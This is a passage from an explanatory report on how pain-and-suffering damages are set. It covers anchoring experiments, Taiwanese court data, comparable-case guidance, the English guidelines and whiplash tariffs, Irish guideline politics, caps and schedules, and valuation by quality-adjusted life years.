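The participants in these experiments knew that no real patient would receive the money, and in the video experiment they decided alone. Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, examined how real jurors discussed the lawyers' figures while deliberating in 31 cases that ended in an award of damages. Jurors criticized the figures, especially requests for pain and suffering, which they often thought irrelevant or outrageous. They responded better to requests based on more objective evidence,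 and those requests influenced them more. Campbell and colleagues cite acceptance rates from this research of 12.5% for requests that the plaintiff supported with specific evidence and 1.8% for those without it. Diamond and colleagues concluded that extreme requests may not have much undue influence.

Much of the apparent contradiction with the experiments disappears because jurors can reject a requested amount and still be influenced by it. Of the jurors who watched the video and heard only the $5 million request, half awarded $1 million or less, a cut of at least 80%. They would probably have sounded very critical if someone had recorded them deliberating, but they still awarded far more than the jurors who heard no request. Detecting this influence requires a comparison group that watches the same trial without the request, and a real trial has no such group.

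Mock juries that deliberate can also consider a request excessive and still award a large sum. The State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics* describes one exercise in which 83% of the mock jurors thought the plaintiff was asking for too much, and they made many remarks about how absurd the request was. All three juries then awarded more than $40 million, well above what the defendant expected.

Jurors may also misjudge how much a number influences them. Behrens and colleagues describe a study in which Krystia Reed and colleagues had 763 mock jurors read about a car accident, with a number relevant to the case, an irrelevant number or no number. The jurors realized that the number had some influence, particularly when it was relevant, but they seemed to underestimate how much. If that holds for real juries, a juror may sincerely call a request ridiculous and still award more because of it.

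Requests may have less influence in court than in experiments. Lawyers choose requests they think they can defend, so real juries may seldom hear one as bare as "award him $5 million". Real jurors also sit through days of evidence, so the lawyer's figure is a smaller part of what they hear. Jurors can also talk a fellow member out of an unreasonable figure. However, in the simulation with the plasterer Thomas Boyd, deliberation raised the average award for pain by two-thirds, so there is little reason to count on discussion to lower awards.

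Behrens and colleagues, who are defense-side lawyers, list real verdicts that landed close to the request. A New York jury awarded $85.75 million for a construction worker's pain and suffering after a request for $85 million. In Iowa, a patient had unnecessary surgery because of a mix-up of test samples. The patient's lawyer asked for $15 million, the clinic suggested $750,000, and the jury awarded $12.25 million, which is closer to the plaintiff's figure than to the $7.9 million midpoint between the two. These cases are weak evidence because the lawyers were looking for examples of inflated verdicts and had no reason to list trials in which the jury ignored the request.

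Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a higher request usually raises the award. How much it does so in real trials remains uncertain.

### Requests and awards in Taiwan

In Taiwan, career judges set the awards, and court records show what each claimant asked for and received. In *Pain and Suffering Damages in Wrongful Death Cases*, Yun-chien Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2015) used these records to study 183 fatal car accident cases from 2008 to 2012, brought by 599 bereaved relatives. On average, relatives asked for about $58,000 for their grief and received about $34,000.

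The correlation between the logarithms of the request and the award was 0.71. Squaring it gives about 0.5, so differences in requests could statistically account for about half of the variation in awards. Using logarithms means the calculation compares percentage differences rather than dollar differences.

Some of this correlation must come from other features of the cases. A young victim's relatives may both ask for more and deserve more. Chang and colleagues therefore estimated two equations together, one for the request and one for the award:

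log award = a × log request + effects of other recorded factors.

The other factors included the victim's age, the relative's relationship to the victim, and the burden of the financial damages on the defendant's income. For individual relatives, a was 1.33, so a 10% higher request was associated with an award about 13% higher. When the researchers added up all the relatives' claims in each case, a was 0.90, so a 10% higher request was associated with a total award about 9% higher.

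A value above 1 is surprising, since an anchor normally pulls a judgement only part of the way towards it. But the estimate for individuals comes from 124 claimants with complete data, and its margin of error runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.1, while the range for whole cases is about 0.3 to 1.5. The data are much stronger evidence of a positive link than of any particular size for it.

In *Pain and Suffering Damages in Personal Injury Cases*, Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) also found that, among 323 people who had survived a car accident or medical malpractice, awards rose with medical expenses, the severity of the injury and the amount requested. Awards were still linked to the amount requested after the researchers accounted for the other factors they could measure.

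This does not prove anchoring, because judges in Taiwan may not award more than the claimant requests. A low request therefore limits the award even if it has no effect on the judge's thinking. If a widow asks for $30,000 and the judge thinks her grief deserves $50,000, the widow gets $30,000 at most.

Requests may also reflect real differences that the court records leave out. Suppose one widow saw her husband die and asks for $100,000, while another had been separated from hers for years and asks for $30,000. A judge who listens to both but ignores the amounts they request might award $60,000 and $18,000. Both awards would be 60% of the request, without any anchoring. In the injuries study, Chang and colleagues describe a request as having a meaningful part, which reflects the claimant's suffering, and a meaningless part, which is exaggeration. They had no reliable way to separate the two.

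Taiwan's court fees discourage exaggeration, but only slightly. The fee is about 1% of the amount claimed, and a claimant who wins only part of the claim pays the fee in proportion to the part they lost. Someone who asks for $60,000 and gets $30,000 pays half of a fee of roughly $600, or $300, while someone who asks for $30,000 and gets all of it pays nothing. Doubling the request is therefore worthwhile if the claimant expects it to raise the award by more than about $300.

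The two-equation method doesn't fully solve the problem either. It assumes that nothing missing from the data affects both the request and the award, and the example of the two widows casts doubt on that. Chang and colleagues tested this assumption in the deaths study and found no evidence against it, but with so few claimants the test could easily have missed a problem. They accept that their result has other possible explanations, but it fits well with the experiments, in which the researchers chose the request and so knew that it carried no hidden information about the injury. Judges also had little else to base the amount on, because Taiwan's civil code gives no guidance on it and defendants made a specific counteroffer to only 6% of the bereaved relatives.

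### Figures from a neutral source

An anchor can come from the law as well as from an opponent. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes a study by Rachlinski in which Canadian trial judges valued pain and suffering in an invented injury case. Half of them first read a reminder that Canada caps such damages at $300,000. Those judges awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others.

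The law sets the cap, and nobody proposed it as the value of this particular injury, but its influence is not necessarily an error. A judge who remembers that the worst injuries bring $300,000 can work out where a moderate one belongs, and the judges who weren't reminded of the cap may have awarded too little. The experiment shows that the reminder changed the awards, but not which group's awards were closer to the right amount.

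By the squared-error formula given earlier, the $5 million request in the video experiment made awards more accurate if the right amount was above roughly $2 million, and less accurate if it was below. A figure shown before a decision can therefore bring decision-makers' awards closer together, at least relative to the size of the awards, while moving them all away from the right amount.

None of the experiments described here used a figure from an AI system, so they don't show whether such a figure would influence jurors more or less than a lawyer's. Jurors know that the plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award, and they might discount a figure from software less because there is no such obvious motive behind it. But they might distrust a machine's valuation of grief. Researchers could test this by showing people the same trial and figure, varying only whether they attribute the figure to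 a lawyer, a court guideline or an AI system.

An AI system's figure could affect an award even if no judge or juror sees the system's answer. A claimant who asks a chatbot what a broken wrist is worth may put the answer into the claim, and the court hears it as the claimant's request. If the chatbot's answer depended on a number in the claimant's question, that number would influence the award too.

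Statistical predictions can similarly preserve the influence of past requests. In the deaths study, Chang and colleagues suggest that judges could start from a regression model's prediction based on earlier cases. If earlier judges gave more to people who asked for more, the model will learn from inflated awards as well as reasonable ones. A judge who starts from its prediction would then be anchoring partly on what earlier claimants asked for.

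Warning people that a figure is only a suggestion is unlikely to cancel its influence, since attacking the $5 million request did not undo its effect. Courts could instead ask decision-makers to write down their own amount before they see anyone else's. They might still change it afterwards, but the record would show how far the figure had moved them.

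## Giving decision-makers past awards or a fixed tariff

Courts can also give decision-makers figures that neither side's lawyers chose. In the loosest arrangement, a judge tells jurors what earlier juries awarded in similar cases and leaves them free to ignore it. A guideline goes further by giving a range for each injury, and some legal systems require judges to explain any award outside the range. In the strictest arrangement, a law fixes the amount and the court looks it up.

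American juries normally get neither past awards nor a tariff, and Avraham notes that no one is allowed to tell them about patterns of awards in comparable cases. *Making the System Work Better* (Blumstein, 2005) compares their task to appraising a house without seeing what similar houses sold for. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2001 that whoever sets an award should know the amounts in similar cases, as English judges do.

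### Showing jurors earlier awards

Critics usually object that a court might choose the wrong cases and so move awards in the wrong direction. Bavli and Mozer tested this in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (2019), a randomized trial of 5,458 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read a one-paragraph case and instructions adapted from real ones, then named an award. About half valued the pain and suffering of Emma, a 29-year-old with a small daughter. Emma had developed a rare cancer because a company polluted her drinking water, and would probably die within six months. The rest set punitive damages against a car manufacturer that had hidden an airbag defect.

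A control group got no further information. Everyone else learned what juries had awarded in earlier "similar" cases, as a list of five awards, a range or an average, and read that they could use or ignore this. The researchers based the amounts on a pilot study in which 400 people had decided the same cases without guidance. These are the lists for Emma's case:

| Past awards shown | Close together | Far apart |
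|---|---|---|
| Centered on the pilot median | $1.12m, $2m, $2m, $3m, $4.7m | $200,000, $500,000, $2m, $10m, $15m |
| Half as large | $560,000, $1m, $1m, $1.5m, $2.35m | $100,000, $250,000, $1m, $5m, $7.5m |

The halved lists simulate what happens when a court picks badly matched cases. A second experiment, with 2,521 people, tested the opposite mistake by using lists with amounts about three times too high.

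Guidance made enormous awards rarer. Without it, 10 of 244 people (4.1%) gave Emma at least $100 million, compared with 33 of 2,463 (1.3%) who saw past awards. The well-matched lists left the median award about the same. Compared with those lists, the halved lists produced lower awards and the tripled lists produced higher ones. Lists had more influence when their awards were close together, so a badly chosen list probably does the most harm when its awards vary little.

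Guidance did not always bring ordinary awards closer together. The middle half of the unguided awards for Emma ran from $50,000 to $5 million, and some lists of widely scattered awards stretched that range. A list running from $200,000 to $15 million suggests to jurors that almost any sum is normal. The second experiment used narrower lists, and the middle range shrank in every condition.

Bavli and Mozer weighed the smaller scatter against the distortion using the average squared error, which combines bias and variance. They treated the typical unguided award as the correct one. In the first experiment, every kind of guidance reduced the error, even the halved lists. The error also fell in every condition of the second experiment, though two of the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

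This result sounds better for claimants than it is, because squaring gives a few huge awards so much weight. For example, 99 of 100 juries might award the correct $2 million in a case while one awards $100 million. If a misleading list led all 100 to award $1 million instead, the average squared error would fall by about 99%, but every claimant would get half the correct amount. Bavli and Mozer checked for this problem by repeating several comparisons with awards capped at $10 million, and by using the average absolute error. Guidance still helped, so its benefit did not come only from removing a few absurd awards.

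The participants earned 20 to 30 cents each, decided alone and saw only a paragraph of evidence. Real jurors would probably produce fewer $100 million awards, and judges would cut most of those, so the gain in court should be smaller. But the direction of the result is credible, since a 1997 experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues also found that ranges and examples of past awards made awards vary less, with little or no change in their size.

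Neither experiment addresses the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld's objection that, if past awards are arbitrary, basing new ones on them treats like cases alike only by giving them all the wrong amount. An experiment that takes the typical unguided award as correct can't detect this error. The median of many past awards is less noisy than any one jury's figure, but it is just as biased if juries generally award too little. Once guided awards are included in the next list of past awards, the error could also become hard to remove.

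Someone also has to decide which cases are similar. Bavli and Mozer suggest that each side propose cases and the judge choose the final set, and that jurors get a summary of the facts so they can assess the similarity themselves. Lawyers would presumably fight over the list as hard as they now fight over the damages request.

### Scales and familiar numbers

Other researchers have tried to help jurors turn their sense of an injury's severity into dollars without showing them past awards. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, by Hans, Reed and colleagues, tested advice that the trial consultant David Ball gives to plaintiffs' lawyers. Ball recommends walking jurors up a scale of harm based on how bad the injury is, how long it will last and how much it interferes with life, and telling them at each step what kind of award would fit. For a serious injury, the lawyer suggests "a great deal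 of money" in a verbal version and something like a million dollars in a numerical version.

Hans and colleagues ran three experiments, with 197 students, 476 online workers and 391 students. Participants read about a plaintiff with a mild or severe concussion. The plaintiff's lawyer offered no scale, a verbal one, a numerical one or both.

Even without a scale, participants awarded more for the severe concussion and chose sums that matched their own view of whether the damages should be low or high, and the scales didn't improve on this. But the numerical scales, with or without the verbal part, reduced the scatter of awards for the severe injury in all three experiments. This supports the idea that jurors mostly agree about which injuries are worse but need help choosing dollar amounts.

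Participants also said the guidance was useful, especially when it combined words and numbers. Real jurors seem to want such help. In interviews that Hans and colleagues cite, some were surprised at how little direction they got, and one said "we were looking for guidance but couldn't get guidance".

Less variation between awards is weaker evidence of better awards here than in the experiment with past awards, because one side's lawyer supplied the numbers. A lawyer who presents a scale in which "high" means a million dollars is partly asking for a million dollars. If a court wanted to use this method, a neutral person would have to write the scale.

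In earlier experiments, the same research group gave mock jurors numbers that already meant something to them, or told them whether a number was large or small. Both methods made awards vary less and track the severity of the injury more closely. Participants who were good with numbers also did better. A reference such as a year's pay may be useful even though it doesn't come from a court case, but somebody still has to choose it, and using ten years' pay instead could change the award.

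### The English guidelines

Judges in England and Wales use a book called the Judicial College Guidelines, which first appeared in 1992. According to CMS's *Sixteenth edition of the Judicial College Guidelines*, the book gives a range, or "bracket", for each type of injury, based on amounts that courts have awarded. A short note explains what puts a case in one bracket rather than another. The guidelines are not law, so a judge can go outside a bracket. Lawyers also rely on them when negotiating settlements.

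The Law Gazette reported that the 2022 edition gave £324,600 to £403,990 for tetraplegia, the paralysis of all four limbs. Suppose a car crash leaves a 30-year-old with this injury. A judge using that edition would:

1. find the bracket for tetraplegia
2. compare the claimant with the note, which puts in the middle someone who is fully aware of the disability, is not in physical pain, can see, hear and speak, and should live at least another 25 years
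3. move up for pain or difficulty communicating, or down for a much shorter life expectancy or little awareness
4. adjust for inflation since the edition appeared, and check the result against recent decisions.

If the claimant matches the description of the middle case, the award is about £364,000 before inflation. The top of the bracket is only 24% above the bottom. Both sides can also see from the note which facts are worth arguing about.

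A group of judges and barristers updates the book. Temple Garden Chambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026) names five people on the working party for the April 2026 edition, including a High Court judge. Most brackets rose by 8.26%, according to Keoghs' *Judicial College Guidelines 18th edition* (2026), and the highest now exceed £500,000.

Besides adjusting for inflation, the editors added an award for miscarriage and revised those for epilepsy and abuse, according to Marsh's *The 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026). Clyde & Co's *Increase to damages for sexual and physical abuse* gives the new range for such abuse as £12,850 to £197,440. Giving miscarriage its own entry is a value judgement, even if the amount comes from past cases.

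The choice of inflation measure also affects the updated award. The Judicial College editors use the Retail Prices Index (RPI), which usually rises faster than the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). If the RPI rose 4% a year and the CPI 3%, a £10,000 award would grow over ten years to about £14,800 using the RPI and £13,400 using the CPI. Clyde & Co's *New 18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines for general damages* says that the editors again declined to join the debate about replacing the RPI.

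A new edition of the guidelines affects negotiations immediately. English court rules let either side make a formal settlement offer, and someone who refuses it and does no better in court may have to pay extra legal costs. The barrister Jack Scott explains in *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)* (2026) that an inflation increase strengthens almost every claimant's offer and weakens almost every defendant's. Suppose an insurer offered £20,000 for an injury, matching the previous edition's value. After an 8.26% rise the injury is worth £21,652, so the claimant can safely refuse.

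### Amounts fixed by law

For most whiplash injuries from road accidents, English judges have much less freedom. A tariff fixes the award for injuries lasting up to two years, and the amount depends almost entirely on how long the injury lasts. These are the three highest bands for accidents on or after 31 May 2025:

| Duration | Whiplash only | Whiplash with minor psychological injury |
|---|---|---|
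| More than 12 months, up to 15 | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| More than 15 months, up to 18 | £3,445 | £3,550 |
| More than 18 months, up to 24 | £4,830 | £4,975 |

Suppose a driver has neck pain for 16 months after a crash in June 2025. The tariff award is £3,445. If the driver also has mild anxiety about traveling by car for those 16 months, the award is £3,550, which is £105 more. In exceptional circumstances, a court can add up to 20%, or £689 for the neck pain alone. Keoghs' *Parliamentary process for updated whiplash tariff* says the 2025 changes did not change this limit.

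The bands create jumps in the award that have little to do with suffering. If the driver recovers after exactly 18 months, the award is £3,445, but one more day of pain raises it by £1,385. The award also depends on the date of the accident. For an injury lasting 20 months, it is £4,215 if the crash happened on 30 May 2025 and £4,830 if it happened the next day. A chatbot that repeats the older official table would therefore give the second claimant a figure that is £615 too low.

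The whiplash tariff rose by about 15% in 2025. The increase covered consumer price inflation from 2021 to 2024 and added a buffer for expected inflation until 2027, a minister told the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Whiplash Injury Compensation Debate*, 2025). Claimants' representatives said the amounts were still far too low, according to Pump Court Chambers' *Latest whiplash regulations effective from 31 May 2025*. The new £4,830 for an injury lasting 18 to 24 months is near the bottom of the £4,350 to £7,890 range that judges awarded before 2021, even before adjusting that range for inflation since then.

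Grief gets a single fixed sum. Under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, the wrongdoer must pay £15,120 for a death on or after 1 May 2020, however close the relationship was. Only a few relatives qualify:

- the dead person's husband, wife or civil partner
- a partner who had lived with the dead person for at least two years
- the parents of an unmarried child under 18, or only the mother if the parents were not married.

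Two parents who both qualify share the sum, so each might get £7,560 if a negligent driver kills their 17-year-old. If the victim is 18, the parents get nothing for their grief, and a child who loses a parent gets nothing for grief at any age. These relatives may still claim for lost financial support. A fixed sum spares families from having to prove in court how much they loved someone, but the short list of eligible relatives is hard to defend because it excludes many people who grieve.

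### Who changes the amounts

Any tariff in money loses value unless someone raises it, and the power to do so lies with different people in different systems.

| System | How binding it is | Who changes the amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial College Guidelines | Judges may depart from the bracket | A working party of judges and barristers |
| Irish guidelines | Judges must give reasons for departing | Judges propose, and both houses of parliament approve |
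| Whiplash tariff | Fixed, plus up to 20% in exceptional cases | The Lord Chancellor, with approval from both houses |
| English bereavement sum | Fixed | The Lord Chancellor, by order |

The whiplash tariff stayed the same for four years. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, published a review of it in November 2024. Official Injury Claim's *Revised whiplash tariff now approved* (2025) reports that the government put the new amounts before Parliament in March 2025, that the two houses approved them in April and May, and that they took effect at the end of May.

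In Ireland, a similar revision stalled. The Judicial Council, made up of the country's judges, adopted its Personal Injuries Guidelines in 2021, and the law required a regular review. After the review, the council backed a 16.7% increase in awards to account for inflation. Kennedys' *Personal Injury Brief* (2025) lists the proposal among the developments of early 2025. Insurers and business groups objected that higher awards would raise premiums. In July 2025 the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, said the government would not ask parliament to approve the increase.

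That decision left the 2021 amounts in place, but their real value had fallen. If prices had risen by 16.7%, an award of €10,000 bought only what about €8,570 had bought in 2021. The government could lower the real value of every award by doing nothing, without arguing that injuries hurt less than before, whereas openly cutting each one by 14% would have required a justification.

One defence of the minister is that the judges' amounts never measured suffering alone. If society pays for awards through insurance premiums, elected politicians have a reasonable claim to decide how much it pays. But then the public should understand that the figures partly reflect what premium payers will tolerate.

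### Caps and schedules

American legislatures have mostly preferred caps, which limit the largest awards and leave the rest unchanged. Congress has repeatedly considered a cap of $250,000 on nonpecuniary damages for medical malpractice. Suppose juries award three patients $20,000, $200,000 and $2 million in such damages. The cap would reduce the third award to $250,000 and leave the first two unchanged. If the first two patients had the same injury, the tenfold difference between their awards would remain.

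Avraham reports Viscusi's observation that caps mainly hurt people with brain damage, paralysis or cancer. Caps can be especially hard on children and people without jobs, who have little or no lost income to claim. Most caps also shrink in real terms because legislators don't link them to inflation. A potential wrongdoer has less reason to prevent the most severe injuries if those injuries would cost him no more than somewhat milder ones.

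The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey has argued that juries can also get around a cap by awarding more for economic losses. In the 1997 experiment by Saks and colleagues, telling jurors about the cap beforehand worked poorly and sometimes increased both the size and the scatter of awards. Similarly, the Canadian judges awarded twice as much after a reminder of their country's cap.

Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein, who documented the variation in awards in Florida and Kansas City, wanted schedules that would guide awards at every level of severity. They proposed a table of amounts by age and severity, a set of standard injury descriptions with suggested awards, and floors and ceilings that vary with the injury. In 2005 Blumstein set out a version for juries:

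1. The jury places the injury in one of about ten categories, mainly by severity.
2. It reads about ten short scenarios for that category and picks the one closest to the plaintiff's situation.
3. Only then does it see a range of awards for that scenario, with a floor, a ceiling, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.
4. It chooses an amount, and must explain any award below the 25th percentile or above the 75th to the judge.

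Suppose the range for a permanently stiff wrist has a floor of $40,000, a 25th percentile of $80,000 and a 75th percentile of $160,000. An award of $120,000 would normally stand. The jury could award $200,000 to a violinist if it gave a convincing reason. It could also award $60,000 with a reason, but not $30,000. Unlike a cap, the schedule protects claimants from unusually low awards as well as defendants from unusually high ones.

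Hiding the amounts until the third step is a sensible precaution, because a juror who wanted to award a large sum could otherwise choose whichever category allowed it. It also stops the amounts from influencing how jurors interpret the injury, although they will still influence the award, as intended.

Writing a hundred good scenarios would be difficult. Avraham cites two New York cases that would both fall into the fifth of the insurance regulators' severity categories. A plaintiff who lost two toes won $1 million for future pain and suffering, while one with permanent back pain won $100,000. Broad categories would produce ranges too wide to help, and narrow ones would be expensive to write and leave the jury less to decide. The English guidelines show that detailed ranges are feasible, but their users are judges, not jurors new to the task.

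Avraham preferred a simpler method, in which the jury would multiply the plaintiff's medical costs by a number that depended on age, and could depart from the result if fairness required it. With a multiplier of two, $20,000 in medical bills would suggest $40,000 for pain and suffering. This is easy to apply, but it works badly where treatment costs are a poor measure of suffering, since a person with an untreatable injury may have small bills but decades of pain.

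### Whether a tariff is worth it

The best argument for a tariff is that two people with the same injury should not get different sums just because different people heard their cases. A tariff makes this much less likely. It should also make settlement easier, and Blumstein expects this to save on witness interviews and trials. If a whiplash claimant and an insurer both accept the medical evidence, they have almost nothing left to dispute about the amount.

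Injured people also benefit from certainty. The economist Patricia Danzon argued that people who dislike risk would prefer a scheduled sum to an unpredictable award with the same average. For example, most people would rather have a definite $50,000 than an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. Her argument assumes that the schedule leaves the average award unchanged, but a government can cut the average when it introduces a schedule, as happened with the whiplash tariff.

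Critics reply that a tariff takes too little account of how the same injury affects different people. Sixteen months of neck pain may be a nuisance to one driver and end another's season as a professional dancer, and a possible 20% addition hardly covers the difference. Defenders can answer that judges and juries do not reliably measure these differences now. When a thousand mock jurors valued the same plasterer's suffering, their awards varied because the jurors differed, and removing that variation would not deprive claimants of anything they deserved. But the critics are right about real differences between claimants, and the tariff needs either more detailed entries or more room to depart from them.

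American criminal courts have already faced this trade-off between consistency and individual treatment. Blumstein modeled the jury schedule partly on the federal sentencing guidelines, which Congress introduced because judges were giving similar offenders very different sentences. Critics then complained that judges could no longer fit the sentence to the person. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, though it did so to protect the right to a jury trial. Blumstein thinks there is no correct balance in this trade-off.

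Another objection to tariffs is that they make the amounts a political decision. Avraham warns that insurers are skilled lobbyists and could capture whatever body sets the amounts, while people who will be injured next year don't yet know it and so can't organize. But a minister who sets a tariff has to publish and defend it, whereas a jury never has to explain the amount it chose. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th May 2025* (2025) records the minister presenting the new whiplash amounts to the House of Lords.

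Public debate is an advantage, but it worked poorly in Ireland, where the government could reduce the real value of awards by not raising them with inflation. An automatic link to a price index would fix that problem, because politicians who wanted to lower the amounts would have to say so.

Even a well-run tariff needs a starting level. That level can come from past awards, as in the English guidelines, or from a political decision, as with the whiplash tariff, but neither source measures how much health or happiness an injury took away.

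## Pricing suffering through quality-adjusted life years

Health economists measure losses of health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit they developed to compare medical treatments. They give each state of health a weight, usually between 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, and multiply it by the years a person spends in that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. A state that people consider worse than death has a negative weight.

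Suppose two treatments cost the same. One raises a patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.1 for five years, a gain of 0.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The other raises it by 0.2 for three years, a gain of 0.6 QALYs, so it is better value. An injury takes QALYs away, and a court could convert that loss into an award by setting a price per QALY.

### Where the weights come from

The weights come from surveys. Karapanou and Visscher (2010), in *Towards a Better Assessment of Pain and Suffering Damages*, describe several ways of asking people about a condition such as chronic back pain:

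- In a time trade-off, people say how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time with the condition. Someone who finds 30 healthy years as good as 40 years with back pain gives it a weight of 30/40, or 0.75.
- In a standard gamble, people imagine a treatment that either cures them completely or kills them, and name the lowest chance of a cure at which they would take it. If that chance is 70%, the weight is 0.7.
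- In a person trade-off, people choose between helping two groups. Someone who thinks an extra year of life for 20 healthy people is as good as one for 25 people with back pain gives it a weight of 20/25, or 0.8.
- On a visual scale, people mark a point between 0 and 100.

Choice experiments are less direct. In *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022) asked 802 British adults to compare pairs of imagined lives, each lasting six months to ten years and ending in death. One choice might be between four years in severe pain and two years with slight anxiety. The descriptions used the EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire with items on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each item has five levels, which makes 3,125 possible health states.

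Nobody could value that many states one by one, so researchers fit a model to the choices:

value of a life = (b − c) × years.

The weight is 1 − c/b, where b is the value of a year in full health and c is the value that health problems take away each year. If b is 2 and severe pain takes away 0.8, a year with severe pain and no other health problem has a weight of 0.6.

These methods often give different weights for the same state. A cautious person may refuse a gamble with even a small chance of death, which raises the weight, yet give up several years of life in a time trade-off, which lowers it. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, argue that people construct their values for unfamiliar states of health on the spot. Jurors seem to arrive at a sum for pain in the same way. Averaging many answers removes most of the noise in a survey, but not bias caused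 by the way the question is asked.

Devlin and colleagues tried a slower method, in which 76 people in England saw charts of their answers and could revise them. Almost a quarter said that no state the questionnaire can describe is worse than death, so people differ even on whether any state should have a negative weight.

### Asking patients or the public

People who live with a condition usually give it a higher quality-of-life weight than people who only imagine it. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5, patients give it 0.7, and the claimant was at 0.9 before the accident. The yearly loss is 0.4 using the public's weight and 0.2 using the patients', so an award based on the public's weight would be twice as large.

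Health agencies in England, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia recommend asking the public how bad a condition is, usually because taxpayers should have a say in how the health service spends their money. Sweden's agency prefers to ask people who have the condition, because they know what it is like.

Elliott and Tsuchiya tested whether knowledge alone explains why the two groups disagree. People with serious anxiety or depression valued that problem much as similar people without it did, but they thought pain took more away from life. If knowledge alone explained the disagreement, they might have valued anxiety and depression differently from other people, but should have valued pain in the same way. The study was exploratory and relied on self-reported health, but it suggests that people in poor health have different preferences as well as better information. A court that used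 only patients' weights would therefore be favoring some people's values over others', and could not justify that by patients' expertise alone.

### A worked example

The basic calculation is short:

QALYs lost = fall in weight × years.

If a knee injury lowers a claimant's quality-of-life weight from 0.9 to 0.7 for three years, the loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 QALYs. That is £18,000 at £30,000 per QALY, or £60,000 at £100,000 per QALY.

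Economists usually also discount future losses, counting later years for less. At a discount rate of 4%, they divide the second year's loss by 1.04 and the third year's by 1.04². The loss from the knee injury is then 0.2 + 0.192 + 0.185 = 0.577 QALYs, or about £17,300 at the lower price. Discounting money makes sense because the claimant can invest an award paid today. Discounting health is more contentious because nobody can invest a pain-free year.

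The discount rate hardly matters over three years but matters a great deal for permanent injuries. At £30,000 per QALY, a loss of 0.2 QALYs a year for 50 years is worth £300,000 without discounting (10 QALYs), about £213,000 at a rate of 1.5% (7.1 QALYs) and about £134,000 at 4% (4.5 QALYs). England's health service once used 1.5% for health benefits, so these assumptions are not extreme.

| Step | In the example | Measurement or value judgement? |
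|---|---|---|
| Describe the claimant's health | A painful knee, some trouble walking | Measurement |
| Give it a weight | 0.9 before, 0.7 after | Surveys measure preferences, but someone must decide whose preferences count |
| Estimate how long it lasts | Three years | Measurement, or a medical forecast |
| Discount later years | 4% | Largely a value judgement |
| Set a price per QALY | £30,000 or £100,000 | Value judgement, informed by what people pay |

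Changing only the price per quality-adjusted life year can more than triple the award for the knee. An economist or language model that quotes £18,000 without stating the price used has made the most important choice on the listener's behalf.

### What a QALY costs

One possible price is the most that a health service will normally pay for a QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their cost. If a drug costs £60,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds two QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY. The standard limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026), up from £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026.

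Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) records a minister's explanation that the government agreed to raise the limit as part of a medicines trade deal with the United States. The limit did not rise because anyone discovered that health was worth more. NICE believes an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. But if courts used the middle of the range, the trade deal would have raised the award for the knee from £15,000 to £18,000.

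England doesn't have a single price either. For very rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because developing medicines and gathering evidence is difficult with so few patients. That is a sensible reason to pay more for a drug, but it doesn't mean a year of health is worth ten times as much to someone with a rare disease.

The most a health service will pay for a QALY mainly reflects its budget. A QALY might be worth £80,000 to a patient even if the service can afford to pay no more than £30,000 for it. A careless driver's insurer is not sharing out a fixed health budget, so the health service's limit is a weak guide to what the driver should pay.

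The alternative is to work out what people will pay for their own health and safety. Someone who would pay £2,500 for a treatment that gains 0.05 QALYs values a QALY at £50,000. Researchers can also start from small risks of death, as in the deterrence calculation described earlier. If people would pay £200 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, that implies £2 million per death avoided. Spread over 40 remaining healthy years, this is £50,000 a year, or about £97,000 if later years are discounted at 4% a year.

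Discounting therefore raises the price of a QALY and lowers the number of QALYs lost. For an injury that takes 0.2 QALYs from each of those 40 years, the two effects cancel exactly, and the award is £400,000 with or without discounting. Inconsistently multiplying the undiscounted price by discounted QALYs would give about £206,000, roughly half as much.

Estimates of what people will pay for a QALY tend to be well above the limits health services set. Karapanou and Visscher cite studies that put a QALY at about €100,000 to €150,000, and a review of 35 estimates with a median of €306,000, all in 2008 euros. Estimates based on the risk of death may be too high for valuing suffering, because people also want to stay alive to earn money and look after their children, and courts compensate lost earnings separately.

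### QALYs against real awards

Karapanou and Visscher want courts to use QALYs for a first estimate of damages for pain and suffering. They argue that, whether the aim is compensation, redress or deterrence, damages should depend mainly on an injury's severity and duration, both of which QALYs measure. Like Geistfeld, they object that the past awards judges now rely on may have been wrong.

QALY weights are averages, so under the proposal the judge would then adjust the award for the claimant's circumstances. Losing a finger, for example, is worse for a musician than for a lawyer. The economist Ted Miller had suggested having experts estimate each claimant's own loss, but Karapanou and Visscher thought that would cost too much and preferred published weights.

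They compared the results with awards from several European countries. To avoid exaggerating, they chose a low price of €50,000 per QALY and a fairly high discount rate of 4%.

| Injury | Yearly loss of QALYs | QALY-based sum | Some actual awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis at 25 | 0.384 | €439,000 | Netherlands €111,630, Greece €128,000, Germany €150,000 |
| Loss of sight in one eye at 43 | 0.109 | €107,000 | Greece €88,000 |
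| Deafness in early childhood | 0.281 | €345,000 | Netherlands €42,543 and €61,828 |
| Leg amputation at 54 | 0.26 | €211,000 | Netherlands €45,500 |

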